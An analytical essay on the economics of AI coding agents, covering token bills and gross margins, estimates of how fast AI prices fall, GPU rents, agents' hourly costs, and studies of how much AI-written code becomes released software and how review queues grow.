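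The relevant measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of the service. Tunguz mentions in passing that the leading AI companies have gross margins above 40%. At 40%, a provider spends 60 cents to serve a dollar's worth of tokens, so the average customer more than covers the cost of inference. Heavy users on flat plans may still cost more than they pay. Gross margin excludes spending on research and on training new models, so a company can earn 40% on its tokens and still lose money overall.

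Price cuts since Gartner's forecast also count against it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80% and Terra's by 20% three weeks after launching them, and that OpenAI attributed the cuts to more efficient serving. Competition from cheap Chinese models may also have contributed, in which case OpenAI might have accepted a lower margin.

Open models limit how far prices could rise. Demirer and colleagues found that they cost almost 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. More than 20 companies run some of these models, and most had no part in training them, so they have no training costs to recover. These companies could still be selling at a loss to gain customers, and Chinese AI companies are fighting a price war. But if closed models became much more expensive, many customers could switch to open ones.

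Even if there is a subsidy, ending it might only delay the fall in prices. Suppose AI companies had to charge 50% more to cover all their costs, while the price of a given level of capability kept falling fourfold a year. That fall would cancel out the increase in about three and a half months. A firm that always buys the strongest model would pay the higher price for longer.

### What a larger bill buys

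A rising token bill isn't a problem if the extra tokens produce enough useful work. If Pike's co-founder had shipped 30 pull requests every working day, $10,000 a week would have come to about $67 each, roughly an hour of the median developer's pay. That is cheap for a feature that would take a person two days, but expensive for updating a dependency. Many firms can't yet tell which they are getting. Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that it was hard to connect the company's AI use with more useful features for customers, which made the costs harder to justify, The Information reported.

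Firms can also send routine work to cheaper models. If a firm moves 80% of its token use to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 72%. If the strong model has to redo a quarter of the moved work, the saving is still 52%, though someone has to notice the failures. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* found in June that total spending was rising faster than firms' willingness to switch. By September, firms had begun to switch. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the strongest models' share of use fell from 53% to 45% in about a month, as companies made mid-priced models the default.

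The top 1% of firms also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August, to about $7,200 a month. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* warns that the drop may not last, because many engineers take holidays in August. Uber's experience suggests that firms can expand their use of AI while keeping spending under control. *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Uber quadrupled the number of employees using the most advanced tools while lowering its cost per token through better caching and cheaper default models. Neppalli Naga said costs had not risen as adoption grew, but he did not say whether Uber was using more computing.

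OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. OpenAI would then bear the cost of failed attempts and needless rereading, and would have a stronger reason to reduce them. Customers' bills would depend on how much work they ordered, and they could compare the price of each job directly with the cost of a developer's time.

A token bill as large as a salary is therefore a choice, since a firm can use coding agents for less. Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia at the time, said an engineer on $500,000 should use $250,000 of tokens a year, but Nvidia profits when people use more tokens. Competition may still limit the choice. If rivals turn $90,000 of tokens per employee into much better products, a firm may have to spend as much to keep its customers. If most of the rivals' tokens go on repeated checks of unfinished work,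 as many did at Pike's start-up, the firm can spend far less and lose little.

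## How fast the price of AI coding is falling

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, and few are about coding. They differ mainly because researchers hold different things constant. Some track the price per token of models that reach a given test score, others track the price of running the whole test, and commercial indexes track the average price customers pay.

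### The price of matching a test score

Epoch AI, a research group that follows trends in AI, published the steepest estimates in 2025. It tracked how the price of matching well-known models' scores on six benchmarks fell as cheaper models caught up. The price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. It fell 40-fold a year for GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions.

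One of the six benchmarks, HumanEval, tests whether a model can write short functions. In March 2023, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems at $37.50 per million tokens. By July 2024, the small model Llama 3.1 8B matched that score at 10 cents per million tokens, a 375-fold fall in price in 16 months. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to all the models in between, and it shows a slower fall of about 37-fold a year.

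The 900-fold rate comes from a much shorter record of seven months. The price of matching GPT-4o's score on the science questions fell 62-fold, from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents in December, and extending the trend line through those prices to a full year gives a fall of roughly 900-fold. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls were the most recent and might not last.

Price per token is a fair guide to the cost of writing one short function, since every model needs about the same number of tokens to do it, but a poor guide to the cost of an agent's work. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that the earlier study isn't ideal evidence for newer models. That study left out reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Small models may also have done well on these benchmarks because their developers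 trained them on similar questions.

### Pricing the whole test

If the price per token falls tenfold but a new model uses four times as many tokens, the cost of a task falls only 2.5-fold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, allow for this by pricing complete benchmark runs. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for that model at the time, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Then they fitted an equation of the form

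log(cost of the run) = a + b × score + c × time

where c gives the yearly change in cost for a given score. (The score enters on a logistic scale, because it can't go below 0% or above 100%.) Their main analysis leaves out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a buyer watching costs would ignore it.

| Benchmark | Subject | Yearly fall in cost | 90% confidence interval | Data points |
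|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, overall, the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Their figure is lower than Epoch AI's partly because they count the extra tokens. Their analysis also starts a year or more later, so it misses the first steep price cuts, and it includes nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

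The coding estimate is very uncertain. The researchers had only 21 data points for SWE-bench Verified, and 13 after they removed the uncompetitive models. The confidence interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of almost 50%, so the data are consistent with no fall at all. Using all 21 points reduces the estimated fall to 1.6-fold. The researchers also had to use current prices for cached input, a large part of an agent's bill, because they had no historical ones. The strongest support for a fivefold fall in the cost of coding is that it is close to the figure for science questions, where the data are much better.

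Meanwhile, the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because the newest models are larger and reason for longer. For frontier models, it rose 3- to 18-fold a year. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the improvement in scores came with higher spending per run. Buyers therefore pay much less each year if they are content with last year's performance, but may pay more if they always want the best.

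### Cheap models and flagships

In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) looks at list prices instead of performance. Du collected 62 prices from 2020 to early 2026 and sorted them into three tiers by price per million input tokens.

| Tier | Price per million input tokens | Time for the price to halve | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 47% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% |
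| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 18% |

These rates are far below fivefold a year because Du doesn't adjust for improvements in the models within each tier. The trend lines also fit badly. Time explains 31% of the variation in the middle tier and only 3% among flagships.

Some of the result also comes from sorting models by price. If a company cuts a flagship from $6 to $4, the model moves to the middle tier, and the cut doesn't appear in the flagship tier's prices. Du also applies the boundaries inconsistently, since the middle-tier example starts with GPT-4 at $30. Still, flagship prices do appear to be falling slowly. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the price of a leading OpenAI model fell from $30 to $8 per million input tokens, or about 30% a year.

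Flagship prices stayed high partly because reasoning models were expensive when they were new. In late 2024, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek offered a rival, R1, for 55 cents. Du argues that o1's price must have reflected market power, since no firm could profitably sell at 55 cents if reasoning were inherently expensive. That assumes DeepSeek was making a profit. Even if it wasn't, the premium for reasoning lasted only until a competitor could copy it.

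### What customers paid in 2026

Epoch AI's price data end in early 2025, the data Gundlach and colleagues used end in November 2025, and Du's end in early 2026. Two indexes have more recent data. Both divide what customers spend by the number of tokens they use. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* is a daily average across leading and open-weight models, while Ramp's index covers American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Phillips (2026), in *The AI boom has a new complication*, compared the two in October.

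| | Silicon Data | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Peak in 2026, per million tokens | $2.07 in late May | $1.22 in late February |
| Fall by late October | 54% | 48% |
| Price in late October | about $0.95 | about $0.63 |

Most of Silicon Data's fall only reversed an earlier rise. The index began in December 2025 and had nearly doubled by May, according to 李's article *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象* on a Chinese financial news site. It must have started a little above $1, so the October figure was only slightly below the starting value. During the rise, customers were probably moving to stronger models faster than individual models were getting cheaper.

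Price cuts account for part of the fall since the spring. OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models in July, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. New models have also been cheaper than the ones they replaced. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, costs 20% less per token than Claude Opus 5. Roytburg reports that between the start of August and early September, the average price Ramp's customers paid fell by 38% for OpenAI's models, to 48 cents, and by 22% for Anthropic's, to 90 cents.

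Customers also switched to cheaper models, though Silicon Data and Ramp disagree about which ones. Steve Hou, Silicon Data's head of research, points to open-weight models. Ramp found that only 6.4% of its customers who pay for AI use open-weight models, and attributes the change to cheaper models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both may be right, because Ramp's index leaves out models from companies other than those two.

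### What an average price mixes together

The average price per token can fall without any change in list prices if developers switch to cheaper models, as the previous section showed, or if they give their agents longer jobs. At Claude Opus 5's rates, the 16-pass coding job from the first section used 2.05 million tokens and cost $3.15, or $1.54 per million. A job twice as long, with 32 passes, uses 6.66 million tokens and costs $7.40, or $1.11 per million, because a larger share of its tokens is cached input at 50 cents per million. If developers moved from the shorter job to the longer one, the average price would fall by 28% while the cost of a job more than doubled.

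Suppose customers then move 30% of their tokens to a model that costs a fifth as much, and finally the providers cut all their prices by 10%.

| Step | Average price per million tokens |
|---|---|
| 16-pass jobs at the original prices | $1.54 |
| Jobs grow to 32 passes | $1.11 |
| 30% of tokens move to a cheaper model | $0.84 |
| Providers cut all prices by 10% | $0.76 |

The average falls by 51% in total, about as much as the two indexes did, but a customer who runs the same job on the same model saves only 10%. Although the numbers are invented, all three changes happened in 2026. Chris Clark, a co-founder of OpenRouter, told Phillips that longer agent sessions were contributing to the decline because so much of their input is cached.

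Some of the other 41 points reflect a real fall in price. If the cheaper model does the work equally well, the customer pays less for the same capability, which is what Epoch AI and Gundlach and colleagues set out to measure. The indexes can't distinguish this from a customer paying less for a model that does the work worse, and they don't measure how many tokens a task takes.

### Why chips became dearer while tokens became cheaper

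AI companies run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which many of them rent by the hour. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that GPU rents rose in 2026 while token prices fell. This looks contradictory, since GPU time is one of the main costs of producing a token. But that cost also depends on how many tokens a GPU can produce:

GPU cost per million tokens = hourly rent / millions of tokens produced per hour

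If a GPU rents for $3 an hour and produces 2 million tokens an hour, the tokens cost $1.50 per million. If the rent rises to $4 and better software doubles the output, the cost drops to $1 per million.

Output per chip seems to have risen quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of its AI chips had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, so rent per unit could have risen by more than 70% without raising the cost of the work.

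Cheap tokens may even help push GPU rents up. They encourage customers to use more of them, so AI companies need more GPUs and bid against each other for the limited supply. They also compete for GPUs to train new models, which adds to demand without producing tokens to sell.

The other possibility is that AI companies are earning less on each token. Phillips thinks their costs already exceed what they can charge, and by a growing amount. OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war, but falling token prices and rising GPU rents don't prove that either company sells tokens at a loss, because profit also depends on output per GPU and the initial margin. The gross margins above 40% that Tunguz mentions could narrow somewhat without becoming losses. Companies that own their GPUs or rent them on long contracts also don't pay the higher rents straight away.

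### Do agents cost more per hour as tasks get longer?

All these figures measure the cost of doing what models could already do. The length of task that agents can complete has been growing exponentially, but if the agents' costs grow even faster, their newest abilities will be too expensive to use. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, where he compared it to Formula 1, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical.

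METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. Ord calculates an hourly cost by dividing the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours the task takes a person. If running an agent costs $20 on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

METR had published a chart of how several models' time horizons grew with the amount spent on each task. From its curves, Ord identified what he calls each model's sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest, and its saturation point, where further spending achieves very little. The lowest hourly costs ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with about $120 for a human engineer. But costs rose steeply as each model approached its limit. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks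 and $120 an hour on two-hour ones. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls "moderate evidence" that the cost of the best performance is rising exponentially. He cautions that the chart covers only a few models, and that METR seems to have estimated the costs of the OpenAI models from those of o1, which was unusually expensive. Without the OpenAI models, much of the trend might disappear.

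The method may also overstate costs because the spending on METR's chart is a limit that applies to every task, and a model's measured horizon depends partly on whether it succeeds at tasks much longer than that horizon. A budget large enough for a four-hour task is more than a typical two-hour task needs, so dividing it by two hours makes the agent look more expensive than it usually is.

Epoch AI addressed Ord's argument in February 2026, in a reply mainly about a related essay of his. It objected mainly that Ord had compared models that were each among the best at release, which leaves out how quickly a given ability gets cheaper afterwards. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only 5 million for the same score. Each of its tokens cost about three times as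 much, but the total cost still fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. The opposite can happen with reasoning models that use more tokens, where the price per token falls but the result costs more.

Epoch AI estimated that the price is falling overall by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 a year. It noted that the decline could slow, since models below a certain size may never make good agents. Small models that learn by imitating larger ones also tend to be brittle and to do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

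Ord and Epoch AI disagree less than it first appears. Ord says that people would have to wait for the newest abilities to come down in price, and Epoch AI's rate gives an idea of how long:

years to wait = ln(cost now / acceptable cost) / ln(yearly fall)

If prices fall fivefold a year, o3's cost would drop from $350 an hour to a human engineer's $120 in about eight months, or in less than six if they fall tenfold. So even if Ord is right about the newest models, high costs would probably delay the use of a new ability by months rather than decades. The delay would grow if each new generation started further above the human cost than the last.

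### A $50,000 task over three years

Epoch AI illustrates its estimate with an imaginary task, copying the web interface of a complex economic model perfectly, which the first capable AI can do only for $50,000. If the cost falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

$50,000 / r^t

The slowest column in the table below uses a rate of 1.6, which Gundlach and colleagues found for coding when they included every model.

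| | 1.6-fold a year | 5-fold a year | 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| After one year | $31,250 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| After two years | $19,500 | $2,000 | $500 |
| After three years | $12,200 | $400 | $50 |

Suppose a person could do the same job in 200 hours, which would cost $13,000 at the median developer's rate of $65 an hour. The AI becomes cheaper than the person after about seven months if its cost falls tenfold a year, ten months if it falls fivefold, and almost three years if it falls 1.6-fold. For a job like this, the difference between 1.6-fold and fivefold matters far more than the difference between fivefold and tenfold, and the coding data are consistent with both 1.6-fold and fivefold.

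Human supervision narrows the gap further. If someone has to spend 40 hours specifying the job and checking the result, that adds $2,600 whatever tokens cost. After three years, the total is $3,000 at the fivefold rate and $2,650 at the tenfold rate.

A March forecast by Gartner (2026) looks much more cautious, but it is for a model of fixed size, not fixed capability. Gartner expects the cost of running a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to fall by more than 90% between 2025 and 2030. A 90% fall over five years is again only about 1.6-fold a year. The forecast leaves out the savings from smaller models learning to do what only larger ones could before, which account for much of the fall at fixed capability. It also describes providers' costs, and Gartner doesn't expect providers to pass all of the savings on to business customers.

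### Which forces could keep prices falling

Gundlach and colleagues divided the fall in benchmark costs into the effects of stronger competition, cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The researchers therefore used the fall among open-weight models to measure how much running costs fell, and attributed the extra fall among all models to stronger competition. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, using an estimate that the chips needed for a given amount of computing cost 30% less each year. They attributed the rest to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data and designs that use only part of a model for each token.

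| | Competition | Chips | Algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 1.15-fold | 1.43-fold | 3.2-fold | 5.3-fold |
| Competition mathematics | 2.5-fold | 1.43-fold | 3.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The three factors multiply to give the total, apart from rounding. Algorithms contributed about the same amount in both subjects, and competition accounted for almost all of the difference between 5-fold and 12-fold.

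Competition is the least likely of the three to keep lowering prices at that rate. A company with a 40% gross margin can cut its prices by 40% before it starts selling at a loss. After that, its prices can keep falling only if its costs do.

Chip supply may now be pushing costs up. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found that the production of AI chips in 2025 was held back by shortages of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processors, and of advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together. 李 reports that top GPUs and high-bandwidth memory remain scarce and may stay so until 2028. If computing stopped getting cheaper, algorithmic gains alone would still cut costs about 3.2-fold a year. If the price of computing rose by 50% a year, costs would fall about 2.1-fold a year, and the $50,000 task would cost more than $5,000 after three years.

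Open-weight models push down the price of a new ability faster when they lag less behind the best closed models. Charles-Henry Monchau, an investment chief at the Swiss financial group Syz, says the lag is only months, according to *Token支出指数，自峰值已腰斩* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. He names Moonshot's Kimi K3 as one cause of the summer's price falls. Open models cost much less than closed ones with similar scores, so a buyer willing to wait a few months may then save most of the price at once. Few of Ramp's customers do this, but the possibility puts pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic.

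Scarce computing is more likely to keep the newest models expensive. When an AI company can't serve everyone who wants its best model, it has little reason to cut the price, and it may charge more at busy times. Monchau says some AI companies already charge rates that rise and fall with demand. For work that today's agents already do well, it seems reasonable to expect prices to fall two- to fivefold a year while chips stay scarce, and they could fall faster if supply catches up. Firms that insist on the strongest model would be safer planning for price cuts closer to the 20% that Anthropic has made between generations.

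## How much of the extra code becomes finished software

Cheaper tokens let firms produce more code for the same money, but users benefit only when that code becomes part of a program they can use. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a May 2026 study of GitHub developers. Demirer and colleagues found much smaller gains in releases than in commits.

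### Before and after adopting AI

Developers often try a new tool when they are busy with a project and about to write a lot of code anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that code to the tool. Demirer and colleagues dealt with this by pairing each adopter with a similar developer who was also busy.

The researchers used Microsoft's internal records of Copilot use and public traces, such as instruction files for Claude Code or pull requests that agents had opened, to work out when each developer adopted AI. They matched each adopter with a developer who was active at the same time one year earlier and had made a similar number of commits over the previous 11 weeks. They chose matches from a year earlier because developers in the same period who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They then compared each person's weekly output with their own earlier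 average. Their main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

As a check, the researchers applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid plan with extra features, showed no clear lasting rise in commits. People who started using Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, made 23% more commits.

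| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Docker, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 23% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 12% |

With supervised agents, which edit code while the developer watches, people changed more than eight times as many lines but put out only 20% more releases. Agents may not have caused all of that increase, since releases also rose by 12% among people who adopted Docker. If the Docker increase happened only because people adopt tools at busy times, agents added about 8 percentage points. But Docker plausibly helps people release software, and if it does, the agents' effect is closer to 20%. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but hardly at all among people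 who used Codex or GitHub's supervised agent, perhaps because Claude Code attracted more skilled developers.

These figures are averages of individual percentage changes, so a hobbyist counts as much as a full-time professional. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the study, less active developers gained more. Supervised agents raised commits by only about 12% among the tenth of developers who had made the most commits beforehand, and agents had no measurable effect on releases among the tenth with the most releases. Total software output has therefore probably grown by less than these averages.

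But the count of releases may also miss some of what AI added. It records how many of a developer's recent projects had a release in a given week, so a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. In a shared project, one person's faster coding may not bring forward a release that also depends on other people's work. Most of the sample had no releases in the 11 weeks before adopting AI, and the release figures leave these people out, including any whom AI helped to release something for the first time.

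### Adding the generations together

Developers who use agents usually have autocomplete as well, so Demirer and colleagues also added up the gains from each generation of tools. For someone who uses autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone, they estimate a cumulative rise of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases. The cumulative rise in lines is about 1,630%. The 741% rise in lines is for supervised agents only, so it isn't comparable with the 30% rise in releases.

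The sums combine different groups of people, because the gains from autocomplete come from developers who adopted it in 2022 and the gains from agents come from those who adopted them in 2025. Agents that work alone also add 34 percentage points to the commit figure but nothing to the release figure, because they stop at the pull request, although people may later release the agents' code. Without these agents, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, so the increase in releases is still much smaller.

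### Why unlimited code has a limited effect

Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort. Turning commits into a pull request, for example, takes the commits and somebody's time to make sure they fit together. If the output of the stage below becomes A times as large while the effort stays the same, then

new output / old output = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

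Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the stage below. As before, σ is the elasticity of substitution, here between material from the stage below and human effort. If σ is less than 1, even unlimited material can raise output only to a ceiling:

maximum output / old output = (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

The researchers fitted the values to the autocomplete results because autocomplete directly affects only the writing of lines. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. The ceiling is very sensitive to σ.

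| Ceiling on output | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.75 | θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 1.26 times | 1.59 times | 2.15 times |
| σ = 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times |
| σ = 0.75 | 8 times | 64 times | 1,000 times |

When σ is 0.25, output approaches its ceiling quickly. With θ at 0.5, doubling the material multiplies output by 1.21, and ten times as much material multiplies it by 1.2595. The ceiling is 1.2599 times the original output.

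A release is five stages beyond a line of code, and each stage absorbs part of the gain. If θ and σ are the same at every stage, the ceiling after n stages is

(1 − θⁿ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

With the fitted values, unlimited lines of code would raise releases by only about 9%. A developer whose agents already write eight times as many lines would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point from having them write 80 times as many. If this estimate captured every effect of cheaper tokens, they would add almost no finished software.

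However, agents do more than write code. The next table compares the gains from supervised agents with the gains the model would predict if agents only wrote code.

| Increase | Predicted from extra lines alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 58% | 187% |
| Commits | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 26% |
| Releases | 9% | 20% |

The prediction is too low at every stage, which suggests that agents also help developers group their edits and prepare pull requests. Help at a later stage increases releases more because the extra work has fewer stages left to pass through. In the fitted model, doubling the lines of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the pull requests raises them by 25%.

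The calculation also assumes that effort in every stage after coding stays fixed, but developers can move time from coding to review and release, as in Gans and Goldfarb's model. If coding took 30% of their time and they moved all of it to the later stages, effort there would rise by 43%. Unlimited code would then raise releases by about 56% instead of 9%. Firms can also move people between stages. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, Demirer suggests that firms make teams smaller and put more resources into merging, releasing and maintaining software.

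The estimate of σ is shaky. It describes autocomplete in 2022, when developers still had to write and submit every change themselves. It also depends on how steeply the gains shrink from stage to stage, and the gains among Docker users shrank in much the same way. Docker users also had larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than autocomplete users. Some of the 228% rise in lines may therefore come from the method and not from AI, and removing that part could change σ considerably. Demirer and colleagues call their model highly stylised and the result suggestive. The estimate is weak support for assuming, as one version of the earlier hiring example did, that tokens will remain a poor substitute for developers' time.

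### More apps, but no more use

The researchers also checked whether the extra software reached users. Between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps appeared on Apple's App Store each month from 2023 to early 2025, and the monthly number had risen to about 100,000 by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. The monthly number of new apps on Google Play had been falling for years, but it recovered from 42,000 in January 2025 to about 60,000. There was no increase on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

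Total use didn't rise with the number of apps. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals for Apple and Google were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome kept falling. More of the new apps also had almost no users. During 2025, the share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

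The researchers conclude from this that the extra apps aren't reaching many people, and they rule out the possibility that users are finding niche apps that suit them better. That goes too far. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell by a third, from 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps seems to have risen by more than half, which would mean that more apps reached ten ratings than before. Total use is also a poor measure of value when people have limited time for their phones. Someone who replaces a mediocre budgeting app with a better one benefits without adding to total use.

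The new apps may be worse on average, or good ones may be harder to find among so many. Three months is also a short time for an unknown app to find an audience. These figures are weak evidence about the price elasticity of demand for software, on which hopes for more developer jobs partly depend, because most consumer apps were already free and cheaper development couldn't lower their price. The figures also leave out programs that people make for themselves and never publish, which may be useful even if only one person uses them.

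### The queue for review

Much of the extra code has to wait for someone to review it. In public projects, Codex had opened 2.6 million pull requests by late December 2025, about seven months after its release, and GitHub's autonomous agent had opened another 690,000.

Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of company records, covering 22,000 developers up to March 2026, to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

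| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | up 16% |
| Average size of a pull request | up 51% |
| Median wait for a first review | up 157% |
| Average time in review | up 200% |
| Median time in review | up 442% |
| Pull requests merged without review | up 31% |
| Large features completed per developer | up 66% |

It may seem odd that review times tripled on average when developers merged only 16% more pull requests. But queues behave this way when reviewers are already busy. If pull requests arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others, a standard formula for a single queue gives

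average days in review = 1 / (reviews possible per day − pull requests arriving per day)

Suppose a team can review 10 pull requests a day and receives 8. Each spends half a day in review. If 16% more arrive, or about 9.3 a day, each spends 1.4 days in review, nearly three times as long. A modest rise in volume could therefore cause much of the delay even if the code were as good as before, though Faros thinks the main problem is that AI-written code isn't ready for review. Larger pull requests would make the delay worse by reducing the number the team can review in a day. Raising the team's capacity from 10 reviews a day to 11.3 would bring the time back down to half a day.

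Faros sells software for tracking and controlling companies' use of AI coding tools, so it benefits when managers worry about those tools. Its comparison has no control group, so some of the differences may come from other changes in the same teams over the two years. The report also leaves out results that weren't statistically significant, which tends to exaggerate the effects that remain. Its most hopeful figure is a 66% rise in completed features, which fits poorly with the idea that review cancels out most of the gains, though teams may have started planning smaller features. In the tenth of the data that covers deployments (new versions put into live use), weekly deployments fell by about 12%.

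Survey evidence is somewhat more favourable. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), from a research programme at Google, found that teams using more AI now deliver more changes, whereas a year earlier they delivered fewer. But RedMonk (2025) points out that greater AI use was still associated with more instability in what teams delivered. Google sells AI coding tools, so its commercial interest differs from Faros's. Survey respondents also may not notice how long their colleagues wait for reviews.

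Other vendors also find that a lot of AI-assisted work stalls. In data from LinearB, which sells software for managing development teams, pull requests written with AI merged at less than half the rate of those written without it (Lines, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*). Suppose a team merges 80% of the pull requests that people write alone and 40% of those they write with AI. Each accepted change then takes 2.5 attempts instead of 1.25, so reviewers have to check twice as many attempts for each change they accept. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, reports in *AI in engineering* (2026) that AI now writes more than half of merged code, but that rising spending on AI has not yet brought a comparable increase in innovation.

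Unsupervised agents contributed little to the review queues that Faros measured, since they opened fewer than 1% of the pull requests. The queues came mostly from people using AI to write more code themselves. If cheap tokens lead companies to run agents around the clock, reviewers could face much longer queues.

### METR's trials of developers' speed

Review is a bottleneck only if AI speeds up the work before it, and a trial by METR in early 2025 cast doubt on whether it does. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers overestimated how much AI had helped by about 40 percentage points. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it tested tools available between February and June 2025.

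METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9%, but METR thinks the trial probably understated the benefit of AI because developers avoided working without it.

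Some developers refused to take part in METR's trial, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. For example, a developer might have eight ordinary two-hour tasks, on which AI saves 10%, and two of these 20-hour tasks. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer submitted only the ordinary tasks, the measured saving would be 10%.

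Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on other things while they waited. METR is now redesigning the trial. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question about value. The difference makes sense if people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, even though the project hardly needed one. This may be another reason why so much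 new code never leads to a release.

The answers are probably too optimistic. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had judged their speed in the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

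### Private software, quality and newer agents

The GitHub study covers only public code. When Demirer and colleagues checked their method against GitHub's internal data, they found it had identified just 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, because the rest used it only in private projects. The study therefore leaves out most of the software that companies write for their customers and staff. Private software may have gained more, because companies can tell their developers to review each other's code promptly, while volunteers on a public project may never get round to it. Many companies also update their websites several times a day without numbered releases, and the study's final stage doesn't describe that work well.

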